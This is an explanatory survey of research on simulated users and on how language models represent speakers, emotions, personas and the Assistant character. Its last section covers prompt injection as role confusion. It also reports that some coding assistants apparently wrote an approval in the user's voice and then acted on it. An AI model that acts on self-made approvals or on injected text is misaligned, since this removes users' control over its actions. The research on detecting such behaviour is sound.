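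Base models nevertheless made better starting points. When Naous and colleagues trained user models from the post-trained versions of Llama instead, perplexity on PRISM was higher, at 18.5 for the small model and 27.3 for the large one. An AI-text detector gave the large model's messages an average score of 57% for being human-written, compared with 80% when training started from the base version. The researchers think post-training, which often uses synthetic text, moves a model away from the way people write, so later training has to undo this first. However, the models trained from post-trained versions kept to the user's role and aim at least about as well as those trained from base versions.

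The table compares prompted assistants with the trained models. The researchers had told the assistants to avoid long messages, spread information over several turns, make occasional typos and end the conversation when they had what they wanted.

| Who wrote the user's messages | Ending the conversation (F1) | Detector's score for human writing | Stayed in the user's role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, prompted | 3.5 | 0.2% | 63.3% |
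| GPT-4o mini, prompted | 15.3 | 0.04% | 80.2% |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 1.4 | 3.3% | 38.9% |
| UserLM-1b | 56.8 | 79.0% | 91.3% |
| UserLM-8b | 63.5 | 80.2% | 94.0% |
| Real users | – | 90.2% | – |

Naous and colleagues tested whether a simulator ended a conversation where the real user had. GPT-4o almost never did. GPT-4o mini mostly kept talking, but when it did leave, it was usually at the right point. Assistant models have to answer every message, so they get little practice in ending conversations. UserLM had an advantage because it was trained on the points where people left.

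In the test of the user's role, a simulated user asked a multiple-choice question, and the assistant said it was unsure and asked the user for the answer. GPT-4o, playing the user, then tried to answer its own question in 61% of cases. The gpt-oss models did a more extreme version of this when they continued the assistant's reply under the user header. Telling a model to act as a user evidently doesn't remove its tendency to answer questions.

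### Harder users or missing information

Naous and colleagues also used the simulators to test GPT-4o as an assistant on 65 maths and coding tasks, with ten conversations per task. It solved 74.6% of them when another copy of GPT-4o played the user, but only 57.4% when UserLM-8b did. They conclude that realistic users are harder to help, and that using another assistant as the user overstates how well assistants perform.

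The results for each type of task suggest that scores also fell because UserLM-8b left out necessary information. The score fell from 70% to 63% in coding, but from 85% to 46% in maths. Every piece of information in the maths problems was necessary, and UserLM-8b passed on only 76.5% of it, compared with 97.1% for GPT-4o. An assistant can't be expected to find the answer if one of the numbers is missing. Real users also leave things out, but they can usually supply what is missing if the assistant asks.

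The software also filtered UserLM-8b's messages in this experiment. It rejected messages longer than 25 words so that the model would reveal information gradually. It also stopped the model from leaving the conversation and from starting messages with "I", "You" or "Here", because these openings had become repetitive. Part of the assistant's difficulty may therefore come from the filters rather than from what UserLM-8b had learned about users.

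### Comparisons with people

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared 451 people with 31 models in the role of a customer. The 165 tasks came from τ-bench, a test in which a customer asks an AI agent to do something such as change a flight or return a purchase. The agent was always GPT-5.2.

They scored each kind of behaviour by how close the model's figure M was to the human figure H:

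similarity = 100 × 2 min(M, H)/(M + H)

For example, 15.3% of people's messages were polite, compared with 49.0% of GPT-4o's, which gives a similarity of 47.6. Four such scores cover style, how much information a message contains, how the customer deals with uncertainty, and reactions such as complaints and changes of approach. The overall index averages these with two more scores, which measure whether the agent succeeded about as often with simulated customers as with people and whether both rated it similarly.

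Separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, while GPT-4o scored 71.2 and UserLM-8b scored 62.0. Short messages made up 29.0% of people's turns but 1.0% of GPT-4o's. Simulated customers also tended to give all their details at once. When something went wrong, they tended to suggest another approach, whereas a person might complain.

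These cooperative customers made the agent look better. It succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people, but did better with most general-purpose simulators and reached 77.8% with some of the top ones. It did worse than with people when the customer was played by UserLM-8b or one of the three other models trained for user simulation or human-like behaviour. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to those models' difficulty in following a complicated role. A fall in an assistant's score therefore doesn't by itself show that a simulated user is realistic, which weakens the conclusion Naous and colleagues drew from their maths and coding tasks.

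UserLM-8b had been trained on open-ended chats with only a general aim, while τ-bench gives the customer detailed instructions. UserLM-8b sometimes opened by introducing itself as a customer service agent. It also gave nearly twice as many identifying details per message as people did (4.8 compared with 2.6), although it had been slower than GPT-4o to reveal information in the earlier tests. Writing like a typical WildChat user is evidently a different skill from playing a particular customer. The people in this study were also playing a part, so the comparison might look different with real customers.

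Better prompts have had limited success. When Zhou and colleagues rewrote the instructions for GPT-5 mini to reflect how people had behaved, some habits became more human, but its overall score on 50 tasks fell from 70.9 to 64.6. In *AutoSim* (2026), simulated users of a search system wrote 37.5 words per message, while real users wrote 12.8. The developers tried a short instruction to be terse, repeated revisions of the prompt, and examples of real messages, but a classifier could still separate simulated from real sessions with an AUROC of at least 0.85. They report that changing the model's parameters closed the remaining gap.

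A single model may also fail to cover the range of human behaviour. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) compares 24 simulators with real users on coding and writing tasks. The simulators reproduced some patterns, missed others and showed some that real users did not. As a first step towards closing the gap, the researchers combined pairs of simulators with complementary behaviour.

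### The coin-flip experiment

Post-training can affect the content of a user's turn as well as its style. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the start of a user's message in which a coin flip would decide between two tasks. The task was to calculate the probability of rolling a total of seven with two dice if the coin landed heads, and a harmful one if it landed tails. In Anthropic's earlier tests, the dice task was among those the model most preferred and the harmful task among those it least preferred. The message broke off just before the user reported the result of the flip.

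The model continued with "heads" 88% of the time, "tails" 1% of the time, and neither word the other 11% of the time. If only the two results count, heads had a probability of about 99%.

A model might favour "heads" because the word is more common in this kind of sentence. The researchers therefore paired each of five preferred tasks with each of five that the model tended to avoid, and used each pair twice, with heads and tails swapped, for a total of 50 versions. The post-trained model still gave much more probability to the result that led to the preferred task, whichever side of the coin that was. The base model usually stayed near 50%.

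The outcome of a coin flip doesn't depend on what anyone wants, so the base model's prediction was better. Post-training mainly targets the assistant's replies, but it had also made the model worse at predicting this part of the user's message. In the experiment with Qwen3.5-2B, training aimed at the assistant's turns similarly changed the follow-ups the model wrote for the user.

Both explanations for how the model handled the anthrax instructions also apply here. The Assistant's traits may have leaked into the user's words, or the model itself may share the Assistant's preferences. Marks and colleagues suggest a third explanation, that the model has learned to predict stories in which events go the way the Assistant would like.

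A narrower explanation is that post-training may have lowered the probability of any text that leads towards harmful content, whoever is speaking. The word "tails" is harmless, but in this message it makes a harmful request the next topic. If this explanation is right, the effect should be much weaker when the less preferred task is merely tedious. If the effect stayed just as strong, a general preference would be the more likely explanation.

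Changing who reports the coin flip could help separate the other explanations. If the Assistant's traits have leaked into the user, the bias should weaken when an automatic scoreboard shows the result, because the user no longer reports it. If the model expects events to suit the Assistant, the scoreboard should also be biased. But a biased scoreboard would also fit a model with preferences of its own, so this test could count against leakage without distinguishing between the remaining two explanations.

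## How speakers are represented inside the model

The competing explanations for the biased coin flips are guesses about what happens inside the model between reading a message and continuing it. Researchers can examine this more directly by recording the model's activations, which anyone can do with an openly available model and a company can do with its own private models.

A model passes each token through a series of layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers called activations, often several thousand of them. Each list defines a point in a space with that many dimensions. Avsian and colleagues found the turn-boundary direction in this space by subtracting one average from another. To find a direction for anger the same way, researchers would subtract the average activations on texts with calm speakers from the average on texts with angry ones.

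Suppose a model represented each token with only two numbers, which averaged (5, 2) for angry lines and (3, 2) for calm ones. The difference is (2, 0), so anger raises the first number and doesn't change the second. A simple probe would label a new token as angry if its first number is above 4, halfway between the averages. Other probes learn a direction by fitting a classifier to labelled examples.

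Steering tests whether a direction affects what the model writes. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, write the operation as:

h ← h + c · μ · v/|v|

Here h is the vector of activations at one layer, v is the direction, and |v| is its length. μ is the typical length of h at that layer, and c sets the strength. At c = 0.5, the software adds a vector half as long as a typical h. If this makes Omar's replies angrier, the direction can influence the output.

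### What a probe score can show

If Ruth writes "I'm furious", a program that only counts angry words will detect her anger. A probe that does equally well on the activations doesn't show that the model has worked out anything more about her. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, therefore compares each probe score with a floor and a ceiling. The floor is the best score obtainable from some simple part of the input, and the ceiling is the best score obtainable from all of it:

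share of the gap recovered = (probe score − floor)/(ceiling − floor)

A probe score of 0.6 covers 83% of the gap between floor and ceiling if the floor is 0.1 and the ceiling 0.7, but only 13% if the floor is 0.55 and the ceiling 0.95. No probe can score above the true ceiling, because the model computes its activations from the same input.

A probe that scores above its baseline shows that the information is in the activations, but later layers may not use it. Steering can provide evidence that the information has an effect, though strong steering may also put the model in a state it never reaches on its own.

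A failed steering test is also hard to interpret. In *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026), a probe on a speech model distinguished angry, happy and surprised speech with 66.1% accuracy at one layer and 67.8% at another, where guessing would give 33.3%. Yet the steering directions for these three emotions were nearly the same, so they missed a difference that the activations contained.

### Emotion directions in Claude

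The most detailed study of how a model represents two speakers concerns their emotions. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) examined Claude Sonnet 4.5 in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*. They asked the model to write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions, conveying the emotion without naming it. They averaged the activations over each story from the 50th token on, then over all the stories for an emotion, and subtracted the average across all emotions. They also removed the main patterns of variation found in emotionally neutral conversations.

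The resulting directions respond to more than emotional words. In one test, a user reports feeling great after taking Tylenol and asks for help getting more. When the researchers changed the dose from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams, the "terrified" direction became more active in the later layers. Only one digit had changed, so counting emotional words could not explain the difference.

The researchers also had the model choose between two activities at a time and used its choices to rank 64 activities by Elo score, the rating used in chess. Steering with the "blissful" direction on the words describing an activity raised its score by 212 points on average, while steering with the "hostile" direction lowered it by 303. How active these directions were on an activity predicted the model's preferences about equally well in all layers, but steering had a strong effect only in the middle layers.

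### Two speakers with different emotions

For the dialogue experiment, a model wrote conversations between a person and an AI assistant on the same 100 topics as the stories. Each speaker had a randomly assigned emotion, so an excited person might talk to a melancholy assistant. The researchers told the model to write six to ten exchanges in which both emotions were evident but never named. They then changed the speaker labels to "Human" and "Assistant".

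They ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 on these conversations and averaged its activations separately over each speaker's turns. For each set of turns, they grouped the conversations once by the human's emotion and once by the assistant's, which gave four directions for every emotion.

| Whose emotion | Tokens in the human's turns | Tokens in the assistant's turns |
|---|---|---|
| The human's | Present speaker | Other speaker |
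| The assistant's | Other speaker | Present speaker |

To compare two directions a and b, the researchers used cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = a · b/(|a||b|)

The product a · b comes from multiplying matching numbers and adding the results. The similarity is 1 for directions that point the same way, −1 for opposite directions, and 0 for orthogonal directions, which are at right angles, like (2, 0) and (0, 5). Moving along one of two orthogonal directions does not change the reading along the other.

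The two directions for the present speaker, one from the human's turns and one from the assistant's, were highly similar. For example, the model represented the speaker's own anger in much the same way in both. The two directions for the other speaker also matched each other. But the present-speaker and other-speaker directions for the same emotion were nearly orthogonal, even when measured on the same tokens.

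Suppose Ruth is furious about the lock and Omar is calm. While the model processes Ruth's words, the present-speaker direction for anger is active. When Omar answers, that direction becomes less active and the other-speaker direction for anger becomes active, although Ruth's mood hasn't changed. If the model had a separate direction for each person's anger, Ruth's would have stayed active through both turns. The representation therefore depends on whose turn it is, like the words "I" and "you", which refer to different people depending on who is talking.

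Near-orthogonality alone would be weak evidence for such a code, because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly always close to orthogonal. Directions fitted to noise would be too. The matches across speakers are harder to explain by chance. Emotions with similar directions for the present speaker also tended to have similar directions for the other speaker.

The researchers then replaced "Human" and "Assistant" with generic labels, "Person 1" and "Person 2". They presented the conversations both as plain transcripts and as stories told by the Assistant, and found the same pattern each time. They did not find a separate set of emotion directions for the Assistant, though they say they cannot rule one out. At least for emotions, the model seems to handle a chat with a user much as it handles a scene between two invented people. This fits the persona selection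 model, in which the Assistant is one character among many.

### How one speaker's emotion affects the other

The other-speaker directions also seem to contain something about how to respond. Sofroniew and colleagues gave the model a plain greeting and steered its reply. The present-speaker direction for "afraid" produced a frightened plea for help, while the other-speaker direction led the model to reassure the user that they were safe. With the other-speaker direction for "angry", the model apologized for an inconvenience that nobody had mentioned.

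The geometry suggests something similar. The present-speaker directions closest to "the other speaker is angry" were "sorry" (0.355), "guilty" (0.338) and "docile" (0.332). The closest to "the other speaker is afraid" was "valiant" (0.268), but "paranoid" and "afraid" also ranked high, so the present speaker may partly share the other's fear. These are the closest matches out of 171, and the highest of so many comparisons would be above average even if there were no real connection. Some of the steered replies were also barely coherent. With the other-speaker direction for "calm", the model answered the greeting with gushing praise for how perfect some unnamed people were.

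Part of this pattern could come from the dialogues themselves. The researchers assigned the emotions at random, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the dialogues and may have written better ones when the two emotions fit together, as with an angry customer and an apologetic assistant. Sofroniew and colleagues point out that such a bias would still be evidence about the reactions the model predicts. It would be weaker evidence about how real people affect each other, and studying that would require the same analysis on recorded conversations.

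### Emotions that last only as long as they matter

The model's emotion directions mostly followed whatever emotion was relevant to the current phrase or to the text about to come. The researchers found no equivalent of the way a person who gets bad news in the morning is usually still sad in the afternoon, even while discussing something else.

They still depended on earlier text. In one pair of messages, the user said that their marriage had been going really well in one and really badly in the other, then described an anniversary party in identical words. During the description of the party, early layers differed little between the two messages, but late layers still differed clearly. The difference was also very clear at the colon after "Assistant", just before the model writes either congratulations or something more careful.

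The researchers wrote eight messages in which the user's feelings differed from those expected in the reply, such as a complaint about a useless answer. The activity of the emotion directions at the colon after the reply's speaker label predicted their activity during the first 20 tokens of the reply with a correlation of 0.87, compared with 0.59 for the end of the user's message. So by the time the model has processed the label, its activations already reflect the tone of the next turn. Eight messages are a small sample, but the result is what one would expect if the label prompts the model to switch speakers.

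A model can also recover a character's emotion when that character comes up again. In 16 short texts, one person felt one emotion and a second person felt another. When a later sentence referred back to the first person, the representation of that person's emotion became active again in the later layers, while that of the other person's emotion stayed low. The model can apparently use attention to retrieve each person's emotion from earlier tokens, without keeping it active in between.

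The researchers also looked for a lasting emotional state. They trained a classifier on dialogues in which characters expressed their emotion, hid it, or talked about something unrelated. On new dialogues of the same kinds, it picked the right emotion out of 15 between 39% and 83% of the time, compared with about 7% for guessing. But when they ran it on ordinary documents, even the highest readings were very low, and the passages that produced them contained little emotion. The researchers concluded that the classifier had probably learned quirks of the invented dialogues, so its accuracy on them is weak evidence of a lasting state.

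Directions derived from dialogues in which a speaker hides an emotion had little in common with the ordinary directions for the same emotions. In one such dialogue, Cameron has lost a promotion that was supposed to help with medical bills, but stays calm in front of a colleague. Steering with the hidden-fear direction made a character whose creditor had threatened to kill him say that he wasn't afraid of anything. This direction seems to represent denying fear rather than feeling it in private.

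There could still be a lasting state that these methods miss, for instance one that no single direction captures. But the model may not need a lasting state. If the text shows that Cameron is desperate, the model can infer this again whenever it matters. It cannot recover a secret word in hangman this way, because the word isn't in the text.

### How far the emotion results extend

The finding about the present speaker and other speakers comes from a single model, Claude, and the researchers work for Anthropic, which develops it. Anthropic has an interest in how people see Claude, and outsiders cannot check the result because they have no access to Claude's activations. However, the researchers published their failed search for a lasting state, and other groups can try the methods on open models.

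Two groups have done so for the directions derived from stories. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, recovered the core results in the base version of Gemma 2 27B, using 205,200 new stories written by Claude Sonnet 4.5. But much of the layout of the emotions was already present in the model's token embeddings, the fixed numbers that represent each token before the model takes context into account.

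*Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) tested two smaller models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. In each, the main axis of variation correlated with how pleasant an emotion is (0.76 and 0.83, compared with 0.81 for Claude). The results for arousal, the intensity of an emotion, depended on which model had written the stories. Both studies support the claim that models have emotion directions. The result that these directions change places when the speaker changes needs to be replicated with dialogues, because it can't be tested with stories.

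### The Assistant Axis

*The Assistant Axis* studies whole characters, not only their emotions, in three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B). The researchers wrote five instructions for each of 275 roles, such as gamer and oracle. They asked the same 240 questions with each instruction, which gave 1,200 answers per role. A judge model removed answers that did not fit the role, and the researchers averaged the activations over the rest to get a vector for each role.

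They then used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors differs most. In all three models, the first component had fantastical characters such as bards and ghosts at one end and reviewers, analysts and consultants at the other. The researchers had left the ordinary Assistant out of this analysis. When they placed it on the same components, it fell very close to the consultants' end of the first but nearer the middle of the next nine.

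The Assistant Axis is the average for the ordinary Assistant minus the average for all the roles that the model fully adopted. One could compute such a difference for any character, such as a pirate, so the axis's existence is weak evidence that similarity to the Assistant is a major way in which characters differ inside these models. Its close match with the first component is better evidence. But that component depends on the list of roles, which the researchers drew up with Claude Sonnet 4, and a list with fewer roles such as ghost and bard might have produced a different component.

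Steering changed the identity that models gave in their answers. When Qwen was told to act as an economist and asked where it came from, it normally answered that a laboratory at Alibaba had developed it. When steered away from the Assistant, it answered that it was born in São Paulo. Stronger steering in this direction made Llama and Gemma write mystical, poetic prose. Steering towards the Assistant made the models less likely to give harmful answers when a prompt assigned them a harmful character.

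The researchers also tried a gentler method, activation capping, which intervenes only when the activations fall below a threshold τ on the axis v:

h ← h − v · min(h · v − τ, 0)

If v has a length of 1 and the threshold is 5, the formula adds 3v when the reading is 2 and nothing when the reading is 6. With the best settings, capping cut harmful answers to such prompts by nearly 60% without lowering the models' combined performance on four benchmarks.

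A model's position on the axis depended mostly on what the user had just said. The latest message explained between 53% and 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell, but only about 10% of the variation in how far it had moved from the previous reply. Like the emotion directions, position on the axis seems to reflect recent text more than a steady state. However, the latest message also reflects the conversation before it, and language models played all the users.

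### Evidence from base models

If post-training selects a character that the base model could already portray, something like the Assistant Axis should exist before post-training. The researchers ran the base version of Gemma on the answers that the post-trained version had written for each role, and found nearly identical components. Because the base model only read these answers, the result shows that it distinguishes the characters, but not that it would portray them in the same way.

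In a steering test, the researchers took the axis from post-trained Gemma and Llama models and added it to the activations of base models, which then completed sentences such as "My job is to". When steered towards the Assistant, the base models more often described supportive professions, such as therapist or consultant, and less often a religious or spiritual purpose. The researchers conclude that the Assistant mainly builds on helpful human characters from the first phase of training and later acquires further traits, such as being an AI.

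Persona vectors provide similar evidence for single traits. Chen and colleagues introduced the method in 2025 for post-trained models. Moskvoretskii and colleagues adapted it to base models by describing a character called Alex, who had either a trait or its opposite, and letting the model continue the text. A judge model kept only coherent continuations that expressed the intended trait. The persona vector is the difference between the average activations for the two sets of continuations.

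They did this at 17 points during the training of the base model OLMo-3-7B, for four traits: evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous. The first usable vectors appeared after about 0.22% of training. Earlier ones might exist, but the method only works on a model that can already write coherent text. Vectors from early in training pointed in a rather different direction from the final ones (cosine similarity of about 0.3), but they could still steer the finished, post-trained model. Unlike the other traits, humour had barely emerged by the end of base-model training.

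The results for Apertus-8B were broadly similar. These findings support the view that post-training adjusts traits the base model can already express. They do not show that every trait of the Assistant comes from the base model, because the four traits are all common in human writing.

### Playing a character or writing about one

An assistant can portray Omar by speaking as him or by writing a story in which he speaks, and the two appear to differ inside the model. *Many Are My Names* (2026) compared them using sparse autoencoders, the tool Kim and colleagues used to find the surprise feature. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the features linked to the Assistant were active 74.2% of the time on average during ordinary answers, and still 56.4% when the model spoke as a character. In stories, they were almost entirely absent. The study's main experiments, on a Gemma model, led to the same conclusion.

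The difference may affect whether it is better to use separate copies of a model or one model that writes the whole script. A copy that plays a single character usually speaks under the assistant's label, so it may keep more of the Assistant persona than a model writing a script does. This could be part of why the copies in the Sotopia experiment gave long, helpful speeches, although nobody examined their activations.

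### What models encode about the user

A model that predicts how a conversation continues could benefit from estimating who the user is. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024) tested for such estimates in Llama-2-Chat-13B. The researchers generated between 2,400 and 4,500 conversations for each of four user attributes (age, gender, education and socioeconomic status), then trained linear probes to predict the user's group from the model's activations. Sofroniew and colleagues cite this work as showing that manipulating the representations can also control the model's behaviour, which is stronger evidence that the model uses them than a probe's score is.

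Garg later compared several well-known probing results, including this one, with baselines computed from the text alone. The wording of the conversations predicted the users' attributes about as well as the probes did. For example, a reader can guess that a user who mentions homework and a bedtime is a child. The model may still combine these clues into an estimate of the user's age, but accurate probes do not show that it does.

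Newer work has used less artificial conversations. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026) trained probes on Gemma and Llama models with two datasets, one of them PRISM, which was also used to test UserLM-8b. The probes did better than guessing or always naming the largest group, but only in some of the later layers, and not for education when Gemma processed PRISM. This extends the 2024 result to newer models. But always naming the largest group is a weaker baseline than one based on the conversation's words, so Garg's objection could also apply here.

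The same study asked Kimi K2.6, a much larger reasoning model, to state the users' attributes. Its answers were more accurate than always guessing the largest group for only two attributes, gender and English proficiency. Because the study probed and questioned different models, its results cannot show whether a single model encodes more about users than it can report.

How researchers collect the activations also affects what a probe can show. *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) added an unfinished sentence, such as "I think the age of this user is", and recorded the activations there. To complete the sentence, the model has to work out the user's age at that point. A successful probe therefore shows that the model can estimate a user's age when the text calls for it, but it doesn't show that the model was tracking the user's age while answering a question about cooking.

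### When the label and the internal role differ

For a chat to work, the model has to process the user's words as the user's and its own as the assistant's. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) finds that the role a model's activations assign to a piece of text can differ from the role given by its label. The study measures this with probes that estimate how likely each token is to belong to a system message, the user, the model's reasoning, the assistant or a tool. The researchers trained the probes only on the words inside each message, without the tokens that mark its role, so that they could not succeed just by recognising the label. The probes also had to work on real conversations, although their training data contained none.

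Such probes could help explain why some coding assistants have reportedly written an approval in the user's style and then acted on it. If the activations on the approval resembled those on a user's message, the model was treating its own text as an instruction from the user. If they resembled those on the assistant's messages, the model acted on the approval for some other reason, and clearer speaker labels might not prevent the mistake.
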